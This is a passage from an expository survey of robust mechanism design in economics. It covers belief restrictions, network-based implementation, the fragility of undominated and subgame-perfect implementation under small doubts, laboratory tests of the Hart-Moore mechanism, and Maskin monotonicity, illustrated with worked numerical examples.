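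The planner's list also has to be accurate. Suppose a bidder of type 0 thinks that each rival's type is 0 with probability 0.11 rather than 0.1. Her value is then 1.068, and the nearest number in the table is 1.06, so her choice in the test identifies her as type 1. The mechanism then checks her later reports against the wrong type, and the theorem no longer guarantees the outcome.

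## When the planner knows something about beliefs

A list of exact beliefs is an awkward way to describe what a planner knows, because few real beliefs will match an entry exactly. A council that has surveyed its residents is more likely to know that their beliefs are close to some estimate, or to know one feature of those beliefs, such as the average type residents expect their neighbours to have.

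### Beliefs close to an estimate

*Locally robust implementation and its limits* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2012) starts from a benchmark belief for each payoff type, such as the one the standard model would assign. A rule is locally robustly implementable if some payments make honest reporting optimal for every payoff type at its benchmark belief and all sufficiently close beliefs. Two beliefs are close if shifting a little probability turns one into the other. The payments may depend on the beliefs that agents report, and each agent is sure that the others hold their benchmark beliefs. Only partial implementation is required. These requirements are weak, and a rule that fails them also fails any stricter version.

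Local robustness is weaker than the ex post condition. Suppose the bridge is worth a(3s − 1) to Ann, where a is the size of her shop and s, which only Bob knows, measures how many shoppers the bridge would bring. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If s is 0, the bridge only takes customers away, and a large shop loses more than a small one. The council wants to build the bridge whenever a is at least 0.5. No payments can make Ann honest at s = 0, because any payment that would make her accept the bridge with a shop of size 0.6 would also make her accept it with a shop of size 0.4.

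Now suppose that in the benchmark Ann thinks s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the council builds, it charges her 0.5(3s − 1), using Bob's report of s, so her gain from the bridge is (a − 0.5)(3s − 1). As long as her expected value of s is above one third, her expected gain is positive exactly when a is above 0.5. Her expected value of s in the benchmark is one half, so honesty remains best at all nearby beliefs. Jehiel and colleagues give a similar example in which the rule responds to both agents' information and every rationalizable message leads to the right outcome.

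Local robustness is easier here because honest reporting requires only that larger shops gain more from the bridge on average. If this inequality holds by some margin, a small change in beliefs doesn't reverse it.

### Information with several dimensions

When private information has more than one dimension, honesty also requires an equality, which has no slack. Suppose Ann knows how much freight she would send over the bridge, a, and how many customers it might bring her, b. Bob knows how much those customers spend, s. Each unit of the bridge's width is worth a + sb to Ann, and the council wants to build a width of a + b/2. If Ann expects s to be 0.5, her expected value for a unit of width is also a + b/2. The council then builds a wider bridge when Ann values width more, and suitable payments make her honest.

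Suppose she instead expects s to be 0.51. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, she values a unit of width at 0.5 and should get a width of 0.5. With a = 0 and b = 0.99, she values a unit at about 0.505 and should get a width of 0.495. If the wider bridge is worth its extra price to her in the first case, it is worth more than that price in the second. So no payments can give her these widths and also make it in her interest to report truthfully. A similar pair of cases exists for every expected value of s other than 0.5.

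The general condition comes from comparing two slopes. Let x(a, b, s) be the width the council wants. An honest Ann's expected payoff rises with a at the rate E[x] and with b at the rate E[sx]. Both are slopes of the same function, so E[x] must change with b as fast as E[sx] changes with a:

E[∂x/∂b − s ∂x/∂a] = 0.

Under a single belief, positive and negative values of the bracket can cancel. If the equation must also hold after a little probability moves to any given value of s, the bracket must be zero at that value. It must therefore be zero at every s, so the equation holds ex post. For each s, the width can then depend on a and b only through a + sb, so the council can no longer choose how to weigh freight against customers.

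If Bob's information also has several dimensions, his incentives impose a matching condition. When a small change in information would switch the decision between building and not building, Ann's value must equal a price that depends only on Bob's information, and Bob's value must equal a price that depends only on Ann's. Jehiel and colleagues prove that for almost all bilinear value functions, which are linear in each agent's information when the other's is fixed, no regular rule meets these conditions. A regular rule is either a smooth rule that responds to both agents' information everywhere or a yes-or-no decision that maximises an objective with those properties. Rules that depend on only one agent's information generically fail too.

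In such settings, knowing beliefs almost exactly is therefore little better than knowing nothing about them. Jehiel and colleagues suggest letting the outcome vary slightly with beliefs instead of requiring it to depend only on payoff types. They cite Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011), who found that this lets a planner get close to the optimal outcome for a substantial range of value functions, whatever the agents believe.

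### Agents who hold a set of beliefs

Agents can also be uncertain. Ann may consider a set of probability distributions for s because she cannot settle on one. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon study what they call optimal incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be at least as good as every lie under each belief in the agent's set. This is stricter than requiring that no lie be better under every belief in the set.

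In the shop example, Ann is still honest if her set contains every belief under which s averages between 0.4 and 0.6. If the set also contains a belief under which s averages 0.3, the condition fails, because under that belief a small shop gains from the bridge at the council's price and a large shop loses. Jehiel and colleagues note that the model is the same whether the set belongs to an undecided agent or to a planner who does not know which belief the agent holds.

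According to Jehiel and colleagues, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon prove that optimal incentive compatibility implies ex post incentive compatibility if the rule also satisfies ex post cyclical monotonicity. That condition generalises the requirement that agents who value an outcome more get more of it, and the shop rule violates it at s = 0. Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, explain how the results are related. If each agent's belief sets are rich and nearby types share the beliefs in them, only the canonical transfers can make honesty optimal for every belief in the sets, up to an amount that the agent's own report does not affect. Making honesty optimal ex post would require the same transfers, and they achieve it under the usual single-crossing and monotonicity conditions. Without those conditions, they may make honesty optimal for every belief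 in the sets but not ex post, as the council's charge to Ann does.

### A known average

Both of these approaches concern partial implementation. *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta 2014, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) shows that knowing something about beliefs can also remove bad equilibria. For each payoff type of each agent, the planner specifies a set of admissible beliefs about the others' payoff types. Allowing only one belief gives the standard model, and allowing all beliefs gives robust implementation. Artemov and colleagues' list lies in between, but they used it for virtual implementation.

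The one change to the deletion procedure is that a message survives a round only if it is a best reply to a belief whose marginal distribution over the others' payoff types is admissible. Battigalli and Siniscalchi introduced this kind of procedure in 2003. The surviving messages are again those that agents could send in some equilibrium, now on a type space that respects the restrictions.

Return to the park with three residents and γ = 0.6, where no mechanism is robust. Suppose the council knows that every resident expects each neighbour's type to average 0.5. In each resident's charge, it can then replace the sum of the neighbours' reports with 1, which is what everyone expects the sum of their types to be. Let Ann's type be θ and her report r, and let the others' types add up to T and their reports to R. Apart from a constant factor, her payoff is

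(θ + 0.6T)(r + R) − 0.6r − ½r²,

and her best reply is r = θ + 0.6(T − 1). The others' reports have dropped out. Since Ann expects T to be 1, she reports honestly whatever she thinks Bob and Carol will say, and the first round of deletion removes every lie. The overstaters and understaters of the earlier example no longer have a reason to misreport. Nor does it matter what Ann thinks her neighbours believe.

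Apart from the same factor, the change adds a transfer of 0.6r(R − 1) to the original scheme. The transfer compensates Ann for the effect of her neighbours' reports on her charge, less the compensation she expects to receive. It works for any positive γ. Ollár and Penta give a two-agent example with γ = 2 and types drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Under the original charges, it is an equilibrium for one agent always to report 1 and the other always to report 0, and the size of the park is then 3 whatever the true types. The added transfer removes this equilibrium.

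The general tool is a moment condition. It consists of a function L of the others' types and a function f, such that an agent of type θᵢ expects L to equal f(θᵢ) under every admissible belief. The planner adds to the canonical transfers a payment of

L(m₋ᵢ) mᵢ − ∫ f(z) dz,

where m denotes the reports and the integral runs up to mᵢ. The planner then picks L to offset the strategic dependence, which is the effect of the others' reports on an agent's best reply. A planner can estimate f from past data, for instance with a regression of one resident's type on another's. If Ann expects T to be f(θ) = 0.6 + 0.8θ, the council replaces 0.6r in her charge with 0.6(0.6r + 0.4r²). Her payoff then changes with r at the rate θ + 0.6f(θ) − r − 0.6f(r), which is zero only when r = θ.

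This particular correction fails if expectations decrease too steeply with type. In the earlier example where Ann's beliefs make every type value the park at 1.1, θ + 0.6f(θ) is the same for all θ, so her payoff no longer depends on her report.

### What if the average is wrong?

Honesty was an ex post equilibrium under the original charges but is not under the new ones. Suppose the residents actually expect their neighbours' types to average 0.55, so that they expect T to be 1.1 on average. With the full correction, everyone overstates their type by 0.06. If all three types are 0.55, the park is 11 per cent too large.

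The council can reduce this risk by using a smaller correction, with a weight w in place of the 0.6 in the added transfer. If the average is 0.5, Ann's best reply is r = θ + (0.6 − w)(T − R), and each round of deletion multiplies the largest possible misreport by 2|0.6 − w|. Honesty is therefore the only outcome if w is between 0.1 and 1.1.

| Weight w | Each round multiplies the largest misreport by | Overstatement if T averages 1.1 |
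|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 (no reports deleted) | 0 if residents play the honest equilibrium |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 |

With a weight of 0.2, the deletion procedure needs many rounds, so the council relies more on common knowledge of rationality. But the same error in the average makes the park only 2 per cent too large. Ollár and Penta find a similar range in a two-agent version with γ = 1.5, where any weight between 0.5 and 2.5 makes the truth the only rationalizable report. In their 2014 paper, they point out that under such schemes a small mistake in a moment condition causes a proportionately small mistake in the outcome, which Artemov and colleagues' test does not guarantee.

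### Expectations that change with the type

In the park, honesty was already an equilibrium, and the council used its knowledge of beliefs only to eliminate the other equilibria. Whether such knowledge can also make honesty an equilibrium depends on how beliefs vary with the payoff type. Ollár and Penta show that if all of an agent's types have the same admissible beliefs, honesty can be an equilibrium only if the canonical transfers already make it one. But if the council knows an expectation that moves strictly with the agent's type, it can make honesty optimal for any rule.

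In one example, a government wants to spend θ₁ + θ₂ on reducing pollution. Spending x is worth θ₁x to Ann but −θ₂x to Bob, so the more Bob dislikes the policy, the more of it the government wants. Under the canonical transfers, Bob's payoff depends on his report r through ½r² − θ₂r, which is lowest when he is honest. If the government knows that Bob expects Ann's type to be half his own, it can add a payment to Bob of 4m₁r − r², where m₁ is Ann's report. Honesty is dominant for Ann, so Bob expects this payment to be 2θ₂r − r². His payoff now depends on r through θ₂r − ½r², which is highest when he is honest.

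The payment is a bet on Ann's type, much like the bets that extract the whole surplus. But to extract the whole surplus, the planner must know the expected value of the bet that exactly absorbs each type's gain. This government knows only the average of Ann's type, so it can calculate the expected value of a bet that is linear in her type but not of most others. Ollár and Penta show that agents therefore usually keep some surplus unless the planner knows one exact belief for each type. They also show that the surplus the planner must leave them cannot grow as the admissible sets shrink.

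### The same distribution, whatever it is

A council may not know what average its residents expect but still think that each resident regards the neighbours as coming from the same population. In *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*, Ollár and Penta (2023) assume only that it is common knowledge that each agent believes the others' types are identically distributed. Agents may disagree about the distribution, and the types need not be independent.

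The council can no longer compensate Ann for her neighbours' reports and take back the expected amount, because it does not know that amount. It does know that she expects Bob's and Carol's types to be equal on average. It can therefore shift her dependence from one neighbour to the other, but it cannot reduce the total.

In their example, Ann's payoff puts a weight of 0.9 on Bob's type and −0.5 on Carol's. Bob's payoff puts 1.2 on Ann's type and −0.6 on Carol's, and Carol's puts −0.8 on Ann's and 1.6 on Bob's. Under the original charges, the deletion procedure removes nothing. The council then adds a transfer to Ann proportional to 0.5r times the difference between Bob's report and Carol's. Carol's report no longer affects Ann's best reply, and Bob's affects it with a weight of only 0.4, the sum of 0.9 and −0.5. With similar transfers, Bob's best reply depends only on Ann's report, with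 a weight of 0.6, and so does Carol's, with a weight of 0.8. After two rounds, Ann's and Bob's reports are within 0.24 of the truth and Carol's is within 0.32. Each bound is then multiplied by 0.24 every two rounds.

Ollár and Penta prove that this way of shifting the dependence is the best available. In a broad class of settings like the park, direct mechanisms can fully implement the rule if and only if the two agents whose total weights on others are smallest in absolute value have totals whose product is below 1. The number of other agents and the strength of their interdependence don't matter. If Bob cared only about his own type, his total would be zero, and the council could make everyone else's best reply depend on Bob alone. This condition is far more permissive than the one for robust implementation, which limits the weights more tightly as the town grows.

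However, it does not work for the park with γ = 0.6, where each resident's total is 1.2 and the product is 1.44. There, a council needs to know something more about beliefs, such as the average. Making everyone's reports depend on two people also makes the result vulnerable to their mistakes. Ollár and Penta report from related work that spreading the dependence equally is safer if the planner does not know who might make an error.

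### What neighbours can see

A planner may also know who can observe whom. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) considers a planner who wants to give a good to the person with the highest valuation but cannot use payments. People who are linked in a network know one another's valuations. The planner knows the network but not the valuations, and does not restrict what people believe about those they are not linked to. The links still narrow the possible beliefs, since no one can be wrong about a neighbour's valuation.

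Everyone also benefits somewhat when the good goes to someone who values it highly. Ann gets her own valuation if she receives the whole good, and a fraction α of Bob's if he receives it. Suppose α is one half, Ann's valuation is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.6. Bob would rather have the whole good, worth 0.6 to him, than see Ann get it, worth 0.4. But the planner can withhold part of the good when reports conflict. If Bob knows that insisting on his claim will get him only half the good, insisting is worth 0.3 to him and conceding is worth 0.4. For Ann, insisting is worth 0.4 and conceding is worth 0.3. When insisting gets an agent a share α of the good, each agent compares the two valuations just as the planner would.

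Makihara proves that a mechanism that gives the good to the person who values it most in every equilibrium, whatever people believe, exists if and only if at least two people are linked to everyone else and so can check everyone's claims. Someone who lacks some of these links may be sure that a person they aren't linked to has the highest valuation and will get the good anyway. False reports then seem harmless to them, so the deletion procedure cannot remove those reports. If the planner assumes that people give every possibility at least some weight, such reports no longer seem harmless, and one person linked to everyone is enough.

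When no two people see everybody, the planner can find the largest group in which two members see all the others and give the good to the group's highest-valuation member. At most, everyone outside the group has a higher valuation than the recipient. An ex post incentive compatible mechanism that picks the right person under honest reports exists whenever nobody is isolated, so the requirement of two well-connected people comes from making the mechanism robust to beliefs. The results also depend on each person agreeing with the planner about which of the others should get the good. If the planner instead maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, and people benefit to different degrees from others' success, a robust mechanism exists only when everyone is linked to everyone else.

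## Complete-information mechanisms when agents are slightly unsure

People in Makihara's network know their neighbours' valuations. Much of the classical theory goes further and assumes complete information, meaning that every agent knows the whole state, everyone knows this, and only the planner is uninformed. This simplification matters because several of the best-known mechanisms designed for complete information work noticeably worse when agents have small doubts.

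Maskin monotonicity is demanding because the planner must rule out every unwanted Nash equilibrium, including implausible ones. In the late 1980s, theorists dissatisfied with this condition began designing mechanisms around refinements of Nash equilibrium, which discard implausible equilibria and so leave the planner fewer to eliminate. In an undominated Nash equilibrium, no agent sends a weakly dominated message, meaning one for which some other message is never worse and sometimes better. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a multi-stage mechanism, each agent's plan must be a best reply from every point onwards, including points the equilibrium never reaches. An agent therefore cannot deter others with a threat that it would be better off not carrying out.

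With these tools, planners seemed able to implement almost any social choice function. Moore and Repullo showed in 1988 that in settings with money, a simple multi-stage mechanism makes truth-telling the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Palfrey and Srivastava showed in 1991 that with at least three agents and strict preferences, a planner can implement any function that satisfies no veto power in undominated Nash equilibrium.

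### A message that only certainty rules out

Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, use an example from Jackson and Srivastava to show what can go wrong. In the example, Ann and Bob both know whether the state is θ′ or θ″, and the planner must choose a, b or c.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, in either state | c | a | b |
| Bob in θ′ | a | b | c |
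| Bob in θ″ | a | c | b |

The planner wants a in θ′ and c in θ″. This violates Maskin monotonicity, because a does not fall in anyone's ranking between θ′ and θ″. The planner uses this mechanism:

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses top | a | a |
| Ann chooses bottom | b | c |

In θ′ the only Nash equilibrium is top and left, which gives a. In θ″ that pair is still an equilibrium, since Ann would get b by moving to the bottom row and Bob would still get a by moving to the right column. Bottom and right is also an equilibrium in θ″, and it gives c. Bob prefers c to b in θ″, so right is never worse for him than left and is better if Ann chooses bottom. Left is therefore weakly dominated, and the refinement removes the bad equilibrium, top and left, and keeps bottom and right.

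Now suppose that when Bob thinks the state is θ″, he leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is really θ′ and that Ann knows it. Ann could plan to choose top in θ″ and bottom in θ′. Against that plan, Bob's choice matters only in θ′, where left gives b, right gives c, and he prefers b. Right therefore no longer dominates left. "Ann always chooses top and Bob always chooses left" is now an undominated equilibrium, and it gives a in both states, which is the wrong outcome in θ″. The same is true even if Bob's doubt is one in a million.

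Bob has little reason to choose left in this equilibrium. As long as Ann chooses top, he gets a whether he chooses left or right, and if he thought she was equally likely to choose bottom by mistake in either state, he would normally prefer right. To choose left, he must think this mistake is much more likely in θ′. But the refinement permits that belief, so a planner who wants a guarantee cannot rule it out.

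### Only monotonic functions survive

Chung and Ely require that a mechanism's undominated equilibria all give the desired outcomes under complete information and still do so, in the limit, along every sequence of situations in which agents' doubts vanish. They prove that if preferences are hedonic, only social choice functions that satisfy Maskin monotonicity can be implemented this way, whatever the mechanism. Preferences are hedonic if an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. Strict preferences are hedonic, and so are those of a taxpayer who cares about a public good and her own tax bill but never about anyone else's.

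The proof follows the example. Suppose a mechanism implements f in undominated equilibrium, and f(θ′) falls in nobody's ranking between θ′ and θ″. Some undominated equilibrium m gives f(θ′) in state θ′, and by Maskin's argument m is also a Nash equilibrium in θ″. If f(θ″) differs from f(θ′), m cannot be an undominated equilibrium in θ″, so some agent's message in m, say Bob's, must be dominated there. That message was not dominated in θ′, so for each message that dominates it in θ″, there is some combination of the others' messages against which Bob's message in m does strictly better in θ′. Otherwise Bob would be indifferent between the two messages in θ′ whatever the others do. With hedonic preferences he would then be indifferent in θ″ as well, and neither message could dominate the other.

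Now suppose only Bob occasionally mistakes θ′ for θ″. When he sees θ″, the state might be θ′, and the others would know it. They might respond to θ′ with the combination that favours his message and to θ″ with their messages in m. If they do, his message does strictly better in θ′ and no worse in θ″, so no other message dominates it. The profile m remains an equilibrium because it was one in both states. The outcome in θ″ can therefore be f(θ′), however rare Bob's mistakes are.

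Chung and Ely change only what agents know, and their agents still care only about outcomes. Earlier work on the fragility of refinements, such as a 1988 paper by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, had introduced rare "crazy" types with quite different payoffs, who might enjoy sending a particular message.

But Bob does have to be unsure of his own preferences. If he knew that he preferred c to b, right would dominate left whatever he thought about Ann. Chung and Ely show more generally that if agents are always certain of their own preferences and unsure only of others', every message that is dominated under complete information stays dominated. They therefore regard their test as too strict for settings such as trade between people who know what the goods are worth to them.

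In one example, a worker chooses high or low effort, which determines the employer's future profit. Both can observe the result, but no court can verify it, so they agree in advance to play a message game that will set the worker's pay. The game can work only if the employer's preferences differ after high and low effort, and a natural difference is that a richer employer minds risk less. With complete information, this is enough to implement the best contract in undominated equilibrium. But the employer may suspect that the worker knows slightly more than she does about the coming profit, and hence about her own attitude to risk. A pay rule that is robust to this suspicion must satisfy Maskin monotonicity. Any gamble the employer would accept in place of a fixed payment when profit is low, she would also accept when it is high. The payment for high effort therefore does not fall in her ranking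 when profit is low, so monotonicity requires the same pay in both cases, and the contract cannot reward high effort.

Chung and Ely also prove a near-converse. If there are at least three agents, slightly stronger versions of monotonicity and no veto power hold, and some outcome is worse than the desired one for every agent in every state, then some mechanism that uses an integer game passes their test.

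### A seller who can challenge the buyer

Moore and Repullo's mechanism works in stages. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studies a version due to Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court cannot tell. The buyer and seller want the price to equal that value.

The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high" he pays 14 and the game ends. After "low" he pays 10, unless the seller challenges him. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good. Each cell below gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's.

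| | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

If the good is worth 14 and the buyer says "low", he will accept the offer after a challenge, because accepting gives him −1 and refusing gives him −2. The seller gains from challenging, so the buyer does better to say "high". If the good is worth 10, the buyer would refuse the offer, so the seller does not challenge an honest "low". Truth-telling is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

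Now suppose the two values are equally likely and each agent sees only a noisy signal of the value. The seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times, and the buyer's about once in 10,000. If the buyer is always honest, a seller who saw "high" and hears "low" concludes that he saw "low". His signal is far more reliable than hers, so she thinks the odds are about 100 to 1 that the good is worth 10, and she doesn't challenge. But then a buyer who saw "high" can say "low" and gain 4, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

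This alone need not worry the planner much, because the mechanism still has an equilibrium in which a buyer who saw "high" lies about 3 per cent of the time, and a seller who saw "high" and hears "low" challenges about 80 per cent of the time. The price is usually right, and lies become rarer as the signals improve. Aghion and colleagues prove that equilibria cannot converge to full honesty by both sides, but they note that their proof does not rule out good outcomes from mixed equilibria like this one.

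The more serious problem is a second equilibrium. Suppose instead that when the signals disagree, the lower one is almost certainly right. The buyer always says "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer plans to refuse if she does. He interprets a challenge, which is off the path of play, as a slip by a seller who saw "low". He then believes that the good is worth 10, so refusing is his best reply. The seller expects to lose from a refused challenge, so she doesn't challenge. The buyer pays 10 for a good worth 14, and this remains an equilibrium however rare the mistakes are.

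Under complete information, the buyer's threat to refuse would not be credible, because a challenge cannot change the mind of a buyer who is certain that the good is worth 14. If his signal has any chance of being wrong, a surprising move can persuade him of almost anything. Aghion and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which requires agents' beliefs after a surprise to be the limit of the beliefs they would form if everyone had a small chance of making mistakes, as that chance goes to zero. This requirement rules out few beliefs here, because some sellers can always be assumed to make more mistakes than others.

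The general theorem covers every mechanism with finitely many stages and messages in which agents see all earlier moves. If such a mechanism uses subgame-perfect equilibrium to implement a social choice function that violates Maskin monotonicity, then arbitrarily small doubts create a sequential equilibrium whose outcome in some state does not approach the desired one as the doubts shrink. As in Chung and Ely's proof, the good equilibrium in one state is also an unwanted Nash equilibrium in another. Subgame perfection excludes it there only because it includes an empty threat, and suitable doubts make that threat credible.

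The doubts in this theorem are small in a strong sense. Under complete information, the state is common knowledge. In the theorem, at every signal profile possible under complete information, each agent is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain of it, and so on at every level.

An early draft by Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), which shares the title *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* with Chung and Ely's paper, explains why this does not contradict the well-known result that sequential equilibria change continuously with the probabilities in a game. That result requires every combination of state and signals to have positive probability, but under complete information wrong signals have probability zero.

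They also draw a lesson for contract theory. Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that ownership of a firm's assets matters because contracts cannot depend on facts that courts cannot verify. Maskin and Tirole replied in 1999 that a staged mechanism can make the parties reveal such facts, so gaps in contracts need not constrain them. If staged mechanisms are this fragile, that reply is much weaker. Aghion and colleagues add an example in which only the buyer learns the good's value. Giving the seller an outside option, which can be seen as ownership of the asset, then allows nearly efficient investment, and they argue that contracts without one do worse.

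### Fines and fear in the laboratory

Equilibria that depend on odd beliefs after surprising moves may never occur in practice. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the mechanism on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student kept the role of buyer or seller for all 20 rounds and faced the same partner at most once in each half. A container was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer. If the seller did not challenge the buyer's announcement, the price was half the announced value, so an honest buyer and his seller split the gains evenly. The fine was 25. After a challenge, the buyer could buy for 25 if he had announced 20, or for 75 if he had announced 70. Unlike in the earlier example, sellers could also challenge a high announcement.

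Each player saw a ball drawn from the container. In ten rounds, all the balls in a valuable container were red and all those in a cheap one were blue, so the players knew the value. In the other ten rounds, 5 or 10 per cent of the balls had the wrong colour.

| Share of misleading balls | None | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who announce 20 after a red ball | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a red ball who challenge an announcement of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

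The first column is surprising because theory predicts no lies when everyone knows the value, yet about a quarter of buyers lied even in the last four rounds. The later stages of the mechanism went almost exactly as predicted. Sellers challenged nearly all lies and only about 4 per cent of honest high announcements, and buyers who had lied usually accepted the second offer.

Buyers' beliefs help to explain why. An honest buyer with a container worth 70 earns 35 if the seller doesn't challenge him and loses at least 25 if she does. A liar earns 60 if unchallenged and 20 if challenged. In a follow-up with 90 participants, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate predictions. On average, buyers thought that an honest high announcement had a 30.4 per cent chance of provoking a challenge, but the actual rate was 9.1 per cent. They put the chance for a lie at 58.7 per cent, but the actual rate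 was 85.0 per cent. Honesty earns about 30 on average and lying 26 at the actual rates, but at the rates buyers expected, honesty earns about 17 and lying 37. Most of the buyers who told the truth also expected to earn less by doing so, which suggests that many preferred to be honest. Buyers who always lied never found out how rarely sellers challenged honest announcements.

To test this explanation, the experimenters removed the seller's right to challenge a high announcement. Lying fell sharply under perfect information but remained common with misleading balls, so doubt about the value itself causes some of the lying. In a further check, buyers lied roughly as often with 1 per cent misleading balls as with 5 per cent.

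It is less clear that buyers lied for the reasons the theory gives. It predicts that a buyer who saw blue and honestly announced 20 will infer from a challenge that the seller saw red. Because both players' balls are equally reliable, he then values the container at 45 on average and buys it for 25. Sellers therefore gain by challenging honest buyers. If players care only about money, sellers make some false challenges and buyers stay honest in the equilibrium the experimenters consider most plausible. Buyers lie in that equilibrium only if they are willing to pay to punish a seller who challenges them.

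Fehr, Powell and Wilkening found evidence of such retaliation in a 2014 paper whose final version appeared in 2021. Aghion and colleagues report estimates from that paper's data that buyers would give up between $0.17 and $0.46 to destroy $1 of the seller's money after a justified challenge. In the 2018 experiment, the experimenters deliberately set this price high, so a liar who refused the second offer would give up 45 to cost the seller 75, or $0.60 per dollar. In the example with values of 14 and 10, refusing costs the buyer 1 and the seller 17, or about $0.06 per dollar, so buyers like those in the 2014 data would refuse. A seller who foresaw this would not challenge, and the mechanism would fail even with perfect information.

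### Reporting at the same time

One response is to keep the goal of implementing any function but design a better staged mechanism. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) propose two-stage mechanisms in which agents report simultaneously. They prove that with complete information these mechanisms fully implement any social choice function under initial rationalizability, which assumes that agents start out believing in one another's rationality but allows them to believe anything after a surprise. This is a demanding test for a staged mechanism, because the buyer's beliefs after a surprise caused the trouble in the buyer-seller example.

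Chen and colleagues also show that the mechanisms still work when agents are slightly unsure of the state. Aghion and colleagues' 2012 theorem implies that no finite staged mechanism for a non-monotonic function can withstand every kind of small doubt, so the new result must apply to a narrower class. Chung and Ely's exception for agents who know their own preferences shows that such a restriction can make a large difference.

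In the laboratory, the new mechanism induced truth-telling with both complete and incomplete information. It also led to efficient investment when a buyer and a seller both had to invest before trading. It produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and participants chose to use it when they had the option. For a practical planner, these results are better evidence than a theorem about vanishing doubts, since the 2018 experiment showed that a mechanism can fail even when participants have no doubt about the state.

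### Accepting monotonicity

The other response is to accept Maskin's condition and look for a mechanism that needs nothing more. Chung and Ely, like Aghion and colleagues, obtain their positive results with mechanisms that rely on integer games, and they consider only pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises. Ignoring mixed equilibria matters more when agents have doubts, because Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can be the limit of pure equilibria in nearby games where players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a planner who cares about robustness cannot ignore mixed equilibria.

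*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the planner can use lotteries and payments, Maskin monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a finite mechanism in which every equilibrium, pure or mixed, gives exactly the desired outcome. Two agents are enough, and nobody makes or receives an extra payment in equilibrium.

Each agent submits a personal report of their own preferences and a full report of everyone's preferences. The planner picks one agent's full report at random and checks it against another agent's personal report. If the two agents' full reports agree and there is no ground for objection based on the personal report, the planner carries out f. There is ground for objection when someone with the preferences in the personal report would want a whistle-blower's reward of the kind that monotonicity guarantees. In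 that case, or if the full reports disagree, the planner usually chooses the outcome implied by the personal report, but with a small probability runs a lottery like Abreu and Matsushima's test, in which an honest personal report is strictly best. The planner imposes large fines when full reports disagree about someone's preferences, but an agent whose statement about another matches that person's personal report receives money instead of paying.

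Suppose the council is choosing between a bridge and a ferry, and Ann's reward for exposing a false claim of heavy traffic is the ferry and 5 in cash. Traffic is light, but Ann and Bob both claim in their full reports that it is heavy. Ann wants to make an honest personal report because it triggers the reward, and the lottery, which now has a chance of running, gives her another reason to be honest. Bob can then collect the fine by changing his full report to match her personal one. If he does, Ann has to change her full report too or pay a fine. Chen and colleagues call this the contagion of truth. The false full reports therefore cannot be an equilibrium, even if the agents randomise.

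Robustness to small doubts then follows with little further argument. In a finite mechanism, any limit of Nash equilibria of nearby games is a Nash equilibrium of the limiting game, whereas a limit of refined equilibria may not satisfy the refinement. So if every Nash equilibrium under complete information gives the right outcome, every Nash equilibrium under sufficiently small doubts gives nearly the right one. This doesn't depend on agents recognising which messages are dominated or on what they would believe after a surprise.

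The fines must generally exceed anything an agent could gain from a change of outcome. With at least three agents, however, they can be as small as the planner likes, provided the whistle-blowers' rewards can be lotteries over outcomes without money. The theorem gives no bound on how small the doubts must be, and the subjects who lied in the 2018 experiment needed little doubt to start. The theorem also doesn't help the buyer and seller who wanted the price to equal the value, because their goal violates monotonicity. "Trade at 10" falls in neither's ranking when the good is worth 14 instead of 10, so monotonicity requires that it remain acceptable, but their goal requires a price of 14. They would need a different goal or a mechanism like the one from 2023.

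## Continuous implementation: keeping the outcome for nearby types

The doubts that upset staged mechanisms were small at every level of belief, but a planner cannot check every level. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, ask which social choice functions a planner can still implement when the model is accurate only at the lower levels. They require only one equilibrium with the right outcome, and they find that this comes close to requiring the right outcome from every rationalizable message.

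### Beliefs that agree up to a point

Two types can have the same beliefs at the first ten levels and very different ones after that. To treat such types as close, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, use a distance that gives each level half the weight of the one before:

d(t, t′) = Σ 2⁻ᵏ dᵏ(t, t′).

Here dᵏ is the distance between the two types' kth-order beliefs. It is at most 1, and it is small if one belief can be turned into the other by moving a little probability any distance and the rest only to nearby points. Two types that agree at the first ten levels are therefore less than 0.001 apart, whatever they believe at higher levels.

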